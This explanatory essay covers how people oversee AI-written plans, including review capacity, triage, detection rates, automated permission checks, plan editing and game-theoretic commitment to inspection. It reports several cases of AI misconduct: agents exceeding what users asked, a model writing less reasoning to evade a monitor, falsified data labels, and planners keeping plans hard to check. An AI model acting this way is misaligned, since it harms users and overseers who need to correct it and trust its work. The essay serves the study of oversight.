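Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, and more developers submitted work, so total output rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each roughly doubled. Counting pull requests probably understates the increase in load, since the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

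The share of pull requests with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the number rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and work beyond that capacity was approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

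Waiting times followed the same pattern. He and colleagues found that the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. For changes on which a human had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, above the roughly 63 hours before the surge. The company sped up overall because more changes were merged without human comments.

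No sudden drop in quality followed. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The automated reviewers may have worked well, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied one firm, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on it, so the surge was probably larger than most companies will see.

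Other evidence suggests that the strain is common but uneven. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes without traces of AI received a formal review from another human, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so it seems to come from a minority who submit many changes.

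### Choosing what to read

An overseer who cannot read everything must choose where to direct her attention, and without a rule she may choose badly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than core members' did.

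*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for ranking reviews by what each is expected to save, rather than by how likely something is to be wrong. Its score multiplies the chance that something is wrong by how fixable it is and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of the review. The hospital can adapt this score to plans, as in the following week of submissions, where harm is in arbitrary units.

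| Plan | Chance of a serious fault | Harm if carried out | Chance that a review prevents it | Hours to review | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the old archive | 60% | 20 | 5% | 10 | 0.06 |
| Replace one ward's label printers (ten such plans) | 40% | 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| Move the pharmacy | 10% | 100 | 50% | 5 | 1.00 |

If the director starts with the riskiest plan, reviewing the archive takes all ten hours and she prevents 0.6 units of harm on average. If she ranks plans by harm prevented per hour of review, she can read the ten printer plans and the pharmacy plan in the same ten hours and prevent 12.2. This ordering can waste time when a long review doesn't fit into the hours left, so she may have to compare combinations of plans.

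Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. When only 144 could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by value selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, about 142 and 144, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 in the first group and 102 in the second. In one run, though, ranking by value left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unreviewed, because such errors are hard to fix, and errors weighted by severity got worse overall.

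The researchers work for a company, they set the scores for fixability and severity themselves, and no human reviewed anything. Their test also gives no credit for rejecting a wrong answer. An overseer with a good fallback can refuse a plan she doesn't know how to repair, so a fault that is hard to fix may still be worth finding. For her, the "chance that a review prevents it" should include refusals. That chance also depends on how often people notice faults, which experiments have measured directly.

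To rank plans by risk, someone has to estimate the risk. If the planner does it, the planner influences both what the plans contain and which ones the director reads. Independent estimates help, but even people disagree about what is risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper also points out that every request for approval uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. A filter that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day may protect less than one that sends five, because the dangerous action arrives among hundreds of routine ones. This result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer and involved no human subjects.

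The director should therefore also read some low-ranked plans at random. Suppose 400 plans a month fall below her cutoff and 8 of them are seriously faulty. If she reads 20, she has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one faulty plan, and on average she will miss 19 out of every 20 faulty plans. To be 95% sure of finding one that month, she would have to read about 125. A small sample gives little protection against any particular bad plan, but over a year she should find about five, enough to show that the ranking misses some faulty plans, and perhaps what kind.

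The results of earlier checks can direct later ones. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which tasks most need human checking as the checks come in. It was as accurate as spreading checks evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one case and 4.5% fewer in another. The savings are useful but modest, and the method aims to estimate quantities accurately, which is easier than catching rare disasters.

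### Letting another AI do the reading

Reviewers already use AI to get more done in the time they have. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Summaries can also make the director's workload manageable. If each of her 20 plans comes with a summary that takes six minutes to read, she can read all the summaries in two hours and spend her other eight hours reading eight plans in full.

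The summariser then determines what she learns about the remaining twelve. If it leaves out the decisive fault in one plan out of five, she can catch at most 80% of the decisive faults, however carefully she reads. She also won't know which summaries are incomplete. Park, whose business dilemmas showed how training narrows an AI's recommendations, warns that a system that frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The warning applies equally to a system that only summarises someone else's plan.

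Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason for caution about having the planner write the summary. In the model, an agent can share information that makes its superior's own investigation easier. If she becomes informed, she picks her favourite option, which gives the agent only part of what its own favourite would, say 60%. If she stays uninformed, the agent gets its way whenever it has learned the facts, which happens with probability e. The agent therefore helps her only if e is below 0.6. In the earlier example, e is 0.53 at k = 2, so the planner would make its plan easier to check. At k = 5, e is 0.71, and the planner would do better by keeping the plan hard to check. This means a busier overseer is less likely to get help, even though she needs it more. A planner trained to explain itself whatever the consequences would not behave this way, but the director can avoid relying on that by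 having a different system write the summary.

The director can also ask for summaries that are easy to check. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* opens the code at the exact place an AI comment refers to and draws their own conclusion. If a summary links each claim to a step in the plan, the director can do the same in a minute or two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of design over telling reviewers to be more careful, and also recommends that a named person give the verdict. Links can't show her what the summary omits, so she also has to read some plans in full before she looks at their summaries, and note which faults the summariser left out.

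## How well do people judge AI plans in practice?

Reading a plan in full helps the hospital's director only if she notices its faults. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of bad plans or actions that the reviewer refuses. This rate means little without the share of good plans the reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every fault. In recent experiments with AI agents, people missed many faults and often felt sure of the work they wrongly accepted.

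Psychologists call one cause *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation more readily than the evidence justifies. People may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. The same overseer may also be prone to the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

### Plans and permission requests in Claude Code

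Claude Code's users refuse 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of changes give the reader the most information. Most products instead show a single line of raw command text. A request to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information (some fall into both groups).

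But a refusal rate doesn't show how well people judge. A user who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop about 39% of the bad ones and the same share of the good ones. Sending a plan back is also the ordinary way to ask for changes, so some refusals may concern only the order of the steps. A user who refuses 3% of commands may be right every time if the other 97% are harmless. Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which plans or commands were bad.

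Anthropic arranged a test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, and reported it in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

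The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only 6 of those (about 5%), so using both together would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had caught the check's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the check missed were apparently harder than average for people to catch too, so a tired human is a poor backup for the check.

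Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted users to accept the automated check as the default, so it had a commercial interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a destructive command. People might be more careful at work, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Most importantly for the director, the test used planted commands rather than plans. A plan gives her more information than a line of code, but its faults may be much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

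Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Tiredness could explain this, or testers may have learned to expect harmless requests after seeing 50 in a row. The later commands may also have reached a less careful group, because people who click quickly get through more requests and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command.

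Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported the same decline. They became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. According to the paper, repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This makes the director's approvals weak evidence of a planner's quality.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

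### How the automated check reviews a command

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check receives the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude's arguments could not lead the check to a bad decision. When its engineers put the explanations and results back, the check became worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. By contrast, a person who reviews a plan is reading the planner's own account of what it will do and why.

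The check's quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass uses reasoning to recheck whatever the first one blocked. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 commands from the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees. They missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

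In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage because the check has to infer what she meant from what she typed. Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure, which would include moving a hospital's pharmacy records.

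The check may also work less well on plans. It tests commands against more than twenty rules that prohibit actions such as mass deletion or sending private data outside the company. These rules would not catch a migration plan that gives nurses two days of training when they need four, because a reviewer has to know something about the nurses to find that fault.

### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a direct test of how people handle plans. It analyses the results of 248 online workers, each of whom did six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The assistant drafted a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the others had to accept it. In each of these groups, about half could approve, correct or override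 every action as the plan was carried out, and the rest could only watch the result. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

The experimenters chose faulty draft plans for three of the tasks and sound ones for the other three. The table shows how often each of the four groups got a correct result.

| Task | Draft plan | No involvement | Editing the plan only | Controlling each action only | Both |
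|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 3. Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In task 1, the user wanted to make two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one exchange. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got a correct result. In task 4, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. Editing had a statistically significant effect in only these two tasks, and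 the averages for the four groups did not differ significantly.

Whether editing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose some plans are flawed, as in task 1, the rest are sound, as in task 4, and the assistant carries them all out automatically. Editing gains 10 percentage points on the flawed plans and loses 20 on the sound ones, so it helps overall only if more than two thirds of the plans are flawed. If people also control each action, editing gains 13 points and loses 7, so it helps overall once about 35% of the plans are flawed. Two tasks are too few to determine the right figure for a hospital, but they show why the right to amend a plan, which is so valuable in the setter model, may be less useful to an overseer who can't tell which parts need changing.

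At the planning stage, participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Judging from the figures for the two groups that could not edit, people trusted the flawed and the sound plans equally often, 87% of the time on average. This comparison is a little unfair to them because a flawed plan could still work, as the credit card plan did 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is a clearer test. It never worked unless somebody changed it, yet at least 80% of each group trusted it.

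He et al. expected editing to make people more critical of the plans. Participants who could edit reported less confidence in the plans and more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, but they were no better at deciding which plans to trust. The researchers suggest this was probably because every draft was tidy and covered most of the task. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

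The trip to Japan shows that even a skilled reader can approve a sound plan and still get a wrong result. The plan was sound, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. Controlling each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Across the experiment, sound plans led to correct results only about two thirds of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing beforehand nor reviewing outputs reliably catches such errors, so people also need to supervise agents while they work.

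The participants were online workers doing someone else's errands in a simulation, and current models draft better plans than GPT-3.5 did. With fewer faults left to fix, harmful edits should make up a larger share of edits. Better drafts may also make the remaining faults harder to see.

### Why people feel sure when they are wrong

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for its users. Users can edit its plan before it starts, and they must approve any action it cannot undo. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts they completed with the agent, 16 were wrong. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an online food order and believed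 this, although the order contained only two.

In the second study, another 12 people saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A plan also describes a process, so its reviewers may be misled in the same way. The hospital's migration plan may sensibly call for staff to copy the allergy lists and then verify them, but leave out that they will verify them only by counting the records.

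The researchers then designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that judging a summary by whether its readers feel well informed can mislead designers.

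*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how 36 participants checked an agent's work on programming tasks. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

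The director could make each of these mistakes after a trial migration. She might open five patients' records and find that they load. This generic check could miss the fact that the new system drops allergies that doctors typed as free text, if none of the five patients has one. Spending longer on the same records wouldn't help, and she would need to look up a patient whose allergy she knows is in free text. And if the new system held 20 fewer records than the old one, she might assume that it had merged duplicates.

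### Doctors reviewing machine-made work

People who judge AI work for a living might do better. Radiotherapy is a good test because each plan specifies exactly how much radiation the tumour should receive and how much the surrounding organs may receive. The review article *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes a study by McIntosh and colleagues (2021), who trained a model to draft such plans. A clinician who did not know which plans came from the model judged 89% of the model's plans acceptable. In direct comparisons with human plans, the model's plan was preferred 72% of the time. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

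Physicians chose the machine's plan 21% less often once the plans were for patients about to receive treatment, even when other reviewers had endorsed it and it measured better than the human one. This looks like algorithm aversion, the reverse of what happened with Claude Code's permission requests, but the physicians may have known something about their patients that the measurements left out. The figures can't distinguish the two explanations because they show which plan each physician chose, but not how the patients would have fared with the other. They do show that doctors can behave differently with real patients than they do in a test without them.

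Later systems have automated more of the process. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* describes software that outlines the tumour and nearby organs and plans the dose after one click. Its plans fell within the range of variation between human investigators. Specialists disagree considerably about where to draw these outlines, so whether a plan is refused may depend as much on the reviewer as on the plan. A hospital would have to get its physicians to agree on what counts as a fault before it could measure how often they catch one.

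Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients have a less exact standard to apply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those needed editing. Editing is more active than clicking "approve", but an edit, like a refused plan, doesn't prove that the doctor caught the important error. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some edits were probably cuts. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

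How well a reply reads is a poor guide to whether it is right. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for accuracy or relevance. A doctor short of time who judges a draft by how well it reads could easily send one with the wrong dose.

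### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments, called DASH, that tested AI tools for battle planning. In the second, in July, human staff and AI tools planned which weapons to use against which targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three candidate plans, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. A general told reporters that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. He said the mistakes were subtle, such as not accounting for the right kind of sensor for the weather, and he expected people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

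The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the tools as about as accurate as people, which is compatible with the general's account because people's plans also contain mistakes. The department says that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 were not, and one reviewer would need 100 hours to check them all at one minute each.

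Even a good reviewer can only partly make up for a weak planner. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plans are invalid. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the invalid plans and 10% of the valid ones accepts 690 plans, of which 60 (about 9%) are invalid. A reviewer with the testers' detection rate of about 14%, who also rejects 3% of the valid plans, accepts 937, of which 258 (about 28%) are invalid. If the planner were right 97% of the time, only 3% of its plans would be invalid without any review.

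The best tool in the third experiment, in September, reportedly reached that level. According to the Air Force's official results, given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes and produced valid plans 48% of the time.

The human planners worked under difficult conditions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put them under a lot of pressure, with unfamiliar problems and a one-hour limit. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and document in the briefing so that its software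 could read them. The 97% figure applies only to that tool. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for making an executable plan.

The experiment may not have tested the kind of mistake that worried the general in the summer. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score 97% without learning to match sensors to the weather.

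These results compare how well people and machines draft plans, and judging plans is a different skill. An airman who forgets a missile's range while drafting under pressure might still notice that a finished plan sends it too far. But one who has never worked with electronic warfare is unlikely to spot a misused jammer in any plan. Henley reports that trust in the tools rose steadily as participants used them, and one officer said the tools' plans were imperfect but a good starting point. Greater trust is an improvement only if people can also tell which plans still need work.

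Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that people and machines working together will outperform either alone. That may be true of battle planning, but combining the two doesn't guarantee it. In the plan-then-execute study, giving people more control did not reliably improve the results. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on workload at a later exercise. Researchers could also measure judgement by giving battle managers both valid and invalid plans and recording which ones they reject.

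### What separates good review from bad

These studies differ too much for a comparison to prove what makes a good reviewer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Still, the evidence suggests that some conditions matter more than a general instruction to be careful.

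Knowing the subject seems to help people judge plans more than knowing AI does. In the plan-then-execute study, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the assistant more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct. Familiarity with AI models did not significantly improve people's judgement of plans. The hospital should therefore care more about whether its director understands wards than whether she understands language models. Where she doesn't understand them, a pharmacist who has never used an AI system may be better at reviewing the pharmacy's part of the plan.

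People need time to judge a plan well, but having time doesn't guarantee that they will. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and practitioners admit to skipping reviews when they are in a hurry. Careful revision can also take far longer than a busy overseer expects. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants revised plans that could contain errors and used them to answer four questions, in sessions that lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, including a tutorial and surveys. But people can spend extra time on checks that could never reveal the fault, as happened with the silent programming defects. Dividing scarce attention between plans is a separate problem from using the time spent on one plan well.

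Reviewers judge a plan better when they have a standard to compare it against. Radiotherapy has one because physicians can calculate how much radiation each organ would receive before they treat anybody. Magentic-UI's users found more errors when the summary listed what the task required. The director could write down in advance that every allergy, including those in free text, must appear in the new system, and then ask for a trial run that tests this. She would then judge whether the trial met the requirement instead of whether the plan seems reasonable, and a tidy layout would influence her less.

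Seeing what a plan does also helps people notice what they have missed. In the plan-then-execute study, participants could not change a plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing currency exchange at that point could not add it. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent carry out the plan in a simulation first, then showing the user both the plan and its outcome before anything real happens. This works for copying records, which the hospital can rehearse on a spare system, but much less well for training nurses.

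An overseer who seldom sees a bad plan gets little practice at recognising one. If one migration plan in 100 has a serious fault, a director who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100 and may conclude that she reviews well. The hospital could mix some deliberately faulty plans with the real ones, have a colleague stop any that she approves, and tell her afterwards what she missed. If she refused 8 out of 20 faulty plans, her measured detection rate would be 40%, although with so few plans the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The colleague should also count how many sound plans she refuses, in case she becomes suspicious of everything. The planted faults need to resemble the planner's real ones, because practice at finding missing pages may not help her notice a mistake like sending the wrong sensor into bad weather.

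## What can the human and the AI commit to?

Suppose the hospital's director resolves in January to check one plan in five, and by June she has found nothing wrong. The planner may be submitting sound plans only because she might check them, so her rule is still as useful as it was in January. Yet on any given afternoon, she does better to skip the check. Economists use the term *time inconsistency* for this problem, in which the rule that is best in advance may not be the one a person wants to follow when the time comes. *Commitment* means binding oneself in advance to a rule that one may later be tempted to break.

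AI companies have the same difficulty, since a pause that was easy to promise years ahead becomes hard to carry out once rivals are close behind. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

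### Promising to review

Game theorists study the director's problem as an *inspection game*. In this example, reviewing a plan lowers her payoff by 1, and missing a bad plan lowers it by 20. The planner gains 2 if she misses its bad plan, perhaps because skipping tests lets it finish sooner, and loses 8 if she catches it. It gets 0 for a sound plan. For now, we assume that a review always exposes a bad plan.

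Without commitment, she can't settle on never reviewing, because the planner would then submit only bad plans and she would want to start, or on always reviewing, because it would then submit only sound plans and she would want to stop. The two sides instead settle at rates that leave neither with a reason to change. If she skips a review, she loses on average 20 times the share of bad plans, which equals her loss from reviewing when 5% of plans are bad. If she reviews a share r of the plans, a bad plan gives the planner 2(1 − r) − 8r on average, which is zero when r is 20%. She therefore reviews 20% of plans, 5% of plans are bad, and she loses an average of 1 per plan.

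Suppose she can commit to reviewing slightly more than 20% of plans, chosen at random. The planner then loses on average by submitting a bad plan, so it submits none, and her only loss is from reviewing, about 0.2 per plan. But once the bad plans stop, her reviews find nothing, so she is tempted to stop reviewing.

Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for a binding promise. If the planner lost 18 when caught, a 10% chance of review would be enough to deter it. But without a binding promise, the director would respond to the harsher penalty by reviewing half as often, and 5% of plans would still be bad, because that is the rate at which a review becomes worth her time. She would still lose 1 per plan, compared with about 0.1 if she had bound herself to reviewing 10% of plans.

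Reviewers miss some bad plans. If a reviewer catches only a fraction d of the bad plans she reviews, she has to review more than a fraction 0.2/d of all plans to deter the planner.

| Share of bad plans a review catches | Share she must review | Average loss with a binding promise | Average loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 80% | 0.8 | 4 |
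| Below 20% | No share is enough | No deterrence | No deterrence |

In the last row, the planner gains on average from submitting a bad plan even if the human reviews every plan. The 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's test would fall in that row, although that rate is for commands, not plans. At that rate, reviewing every plan would deter the planner only if it lost more than about 12.7 when caught, instead of 8.

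Software can help the director keep her promise by picking plans at random and holding each one until she has opened it, but it cannot make her read them. Planting faulty plans among the real ones gives her a reason to read them, because there are then always faulty plans to find. If slightly more than 5% of the plans she sees were planted, and missing a planted fault hurts her as much as missing a real one, a review is worth her time even when the planner has stopped submitting bad plans.

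### Does an AI planner respond to deterrence?

The inspection game assumes that the planner's behaviour depends on its chance of getting caught, but many faults occur regardless of that chance. If the planner makes honest mistakes in 2% of its plans whatever the director does, even a perfect review saves her only 0.4 on average, less than the 1 she gives up to do it. She would do better to review only plans that are riskier than average.

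Deterrence could affect a trained AI system by two routes. First, training may have penalised bad plans that reviewers caught. The planner's behaviour then reflects how often and how well people checked during training, and a promise the director makes afterwards cannot change it unless the vendor trains the planner further on her hospital's results. Second, the planner may reason during a task about who will check its work. Announcing a review rate can then matter if the planner treats the announcement as true and getting caught would interfere with something it is aiming at. The hospital can withdraw the planner's permissions, but whether the planner then loses 8, or anything at all, depends on its training.

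Some evidence supports the second route. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model sometimes reasoned about how others would grade or monitor it. In one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor would read its written reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately less, which occasionally let it evade that monitor. OpenAI adds that its concerns about monitoring rest largely on tests that deliberately encouraged evasion. Still, the finding suggests that announcing reviews can make misbehavior harder to detect, whereas in the inspection game it changes only how often the planner misbehaves. If the announcement also lowered the detection rate from 50% to 25%, the director would have to review twice as many plans to get the same deterrence.

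Giving a reason may sometimes work without a threat. The same system card describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The rate was low to begin with, and Apollo warned that low rates were weak evidence because the model often showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test. But adding an explanation to the planner's instructions takes the hospital almost no effort.

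### Promising to refuse plans outside a limit

The director can also commit to accepting only certain plans. In the earlier example, the hospital had to run its old and new record systems side by side for between 0 and 100 days, and the planner aimed 10 days too high. The director could let the planner choose any length up to a cap and refuse anything longer.

Call the cap c, on a scale where 100 days is 1, and the planner's bias b. The planner chooses its preferred length, x + b, whenever that is below the cap, and otherwise chooses c. The director's average loss is then

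b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

The first term comes from the cases in which the planner gets its way, and the second from those in which it hits the cap. Raising the cap slightly increases her loss at the rate b² and reduces it at the rate (1 − c)², so the best cap is where the two are equal, at c = 1 − b. Putting this into the formula gives a loss of

b² − 4b³/3.

With a bias of 10 days, the best cap is 90 days and her loss is 0.0087. She would lose 0.01 with no cap and 0.031 if she made the decision herself using the planner's advice. The planner hits the cap whenever the right length is between 80 and 100 days, and 90 is the middle of that range.

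| Bias | Best cap | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 95 days | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 10 days | 90 days | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| 20 days | 80 days | 0.029 | 0.04 |
| 30 days | 70 days | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 50 days | 50 days | 0.083 | 0.25 |

A cap adds little when the planner's bias is small and known, but it is much more useful when there is a small chance that the bias is extreme. In the earlier example, where that chance was 3%, the director's average loss from delegating without a limit was about 0.12. With a cap of 95 days, which suits the 5-day bias she thought most likely, her average loss falls to about 0.011, because the worst the planner can do is choose 95 days every time.

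The cap only works if the planner expects her to enforce it. Suppose she has promised to refuse any plan that runs both systems for more than 90 days, and the planner asks for 100. If she refuses, they run for only 50. She knows the planner's bias and concludes that 90 days are needed. Accepting gives her 10 days more than she needs, while refusing leaves her 40 days short, so she accepts, which means her promise was not credible.

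### Choosing the fallback so that refusal is credible

The remedy is to change what happens when she refuses. *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008) shows that a principal can get her best achievable outcome with only a veto, if she chooses the right fallback in advance. The working-paper version (Mylovanov, 2005) uses the same uniform example and sets the fallback equal to the cap. In the hospital, both systems would run for 90 days unless the director approved something else.

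If the planner now proposes 60 days, she works out that 50 are needed. She would prefer 50, but her only choices are 60 and 90, so she approves. If it proposes 100, she concludes that 90 are needed and refuses, because refusing gives her 90. If it proposes 95, she concludes that 85 are needed and refuses, because 90 is closer to 85 than 95 is. She follows the rule in every case and is never tempted to break it. The planner can foresee this, so it proposes its preferred length, up to a maximum of 90 days.

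A fallback of 80 days would not work as well. If the planner proposed 85 days, she would infer that 75 were needed and refuse, since 80 is closer to 75 than 85 is. The planner would then have reason to distort its proposals in that range, and she would learn less from them. With a fallback of 100 days, the planner could get 100 days by provoking a refusal, but this would raise her loss only from 0.0087 to 0.0093. A fallback of 50 days gives a much larger loss of about 0.015, the same as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. If the hospital isn't sure of the planner's bias, it should therefore set the fallback too high rather than too low.

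In Romer and Rosenthal's model of budgets, the director wanted a fallback as close as possible to her own ideal, because she already knew what she wanted and had nothing to learn from the planner. Here, a comfortable fallback hurts her because it tempts her to refuse proposals that reveal useful information. The smaller the planner's bias, the more extreme the best fallback becomes.

Mylovanov uses the choice of fallback to explain a disagreement among economists. Dessein found that full delegation usually beats a veto, while *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a model with the opposite result. Dessein took the fallback as given. With the fallback fixed at 50 days, delegation beats a veto for any bias up to about 17 days. Once the principal can choose the fallback, a veto can do as well as any other arrangement.

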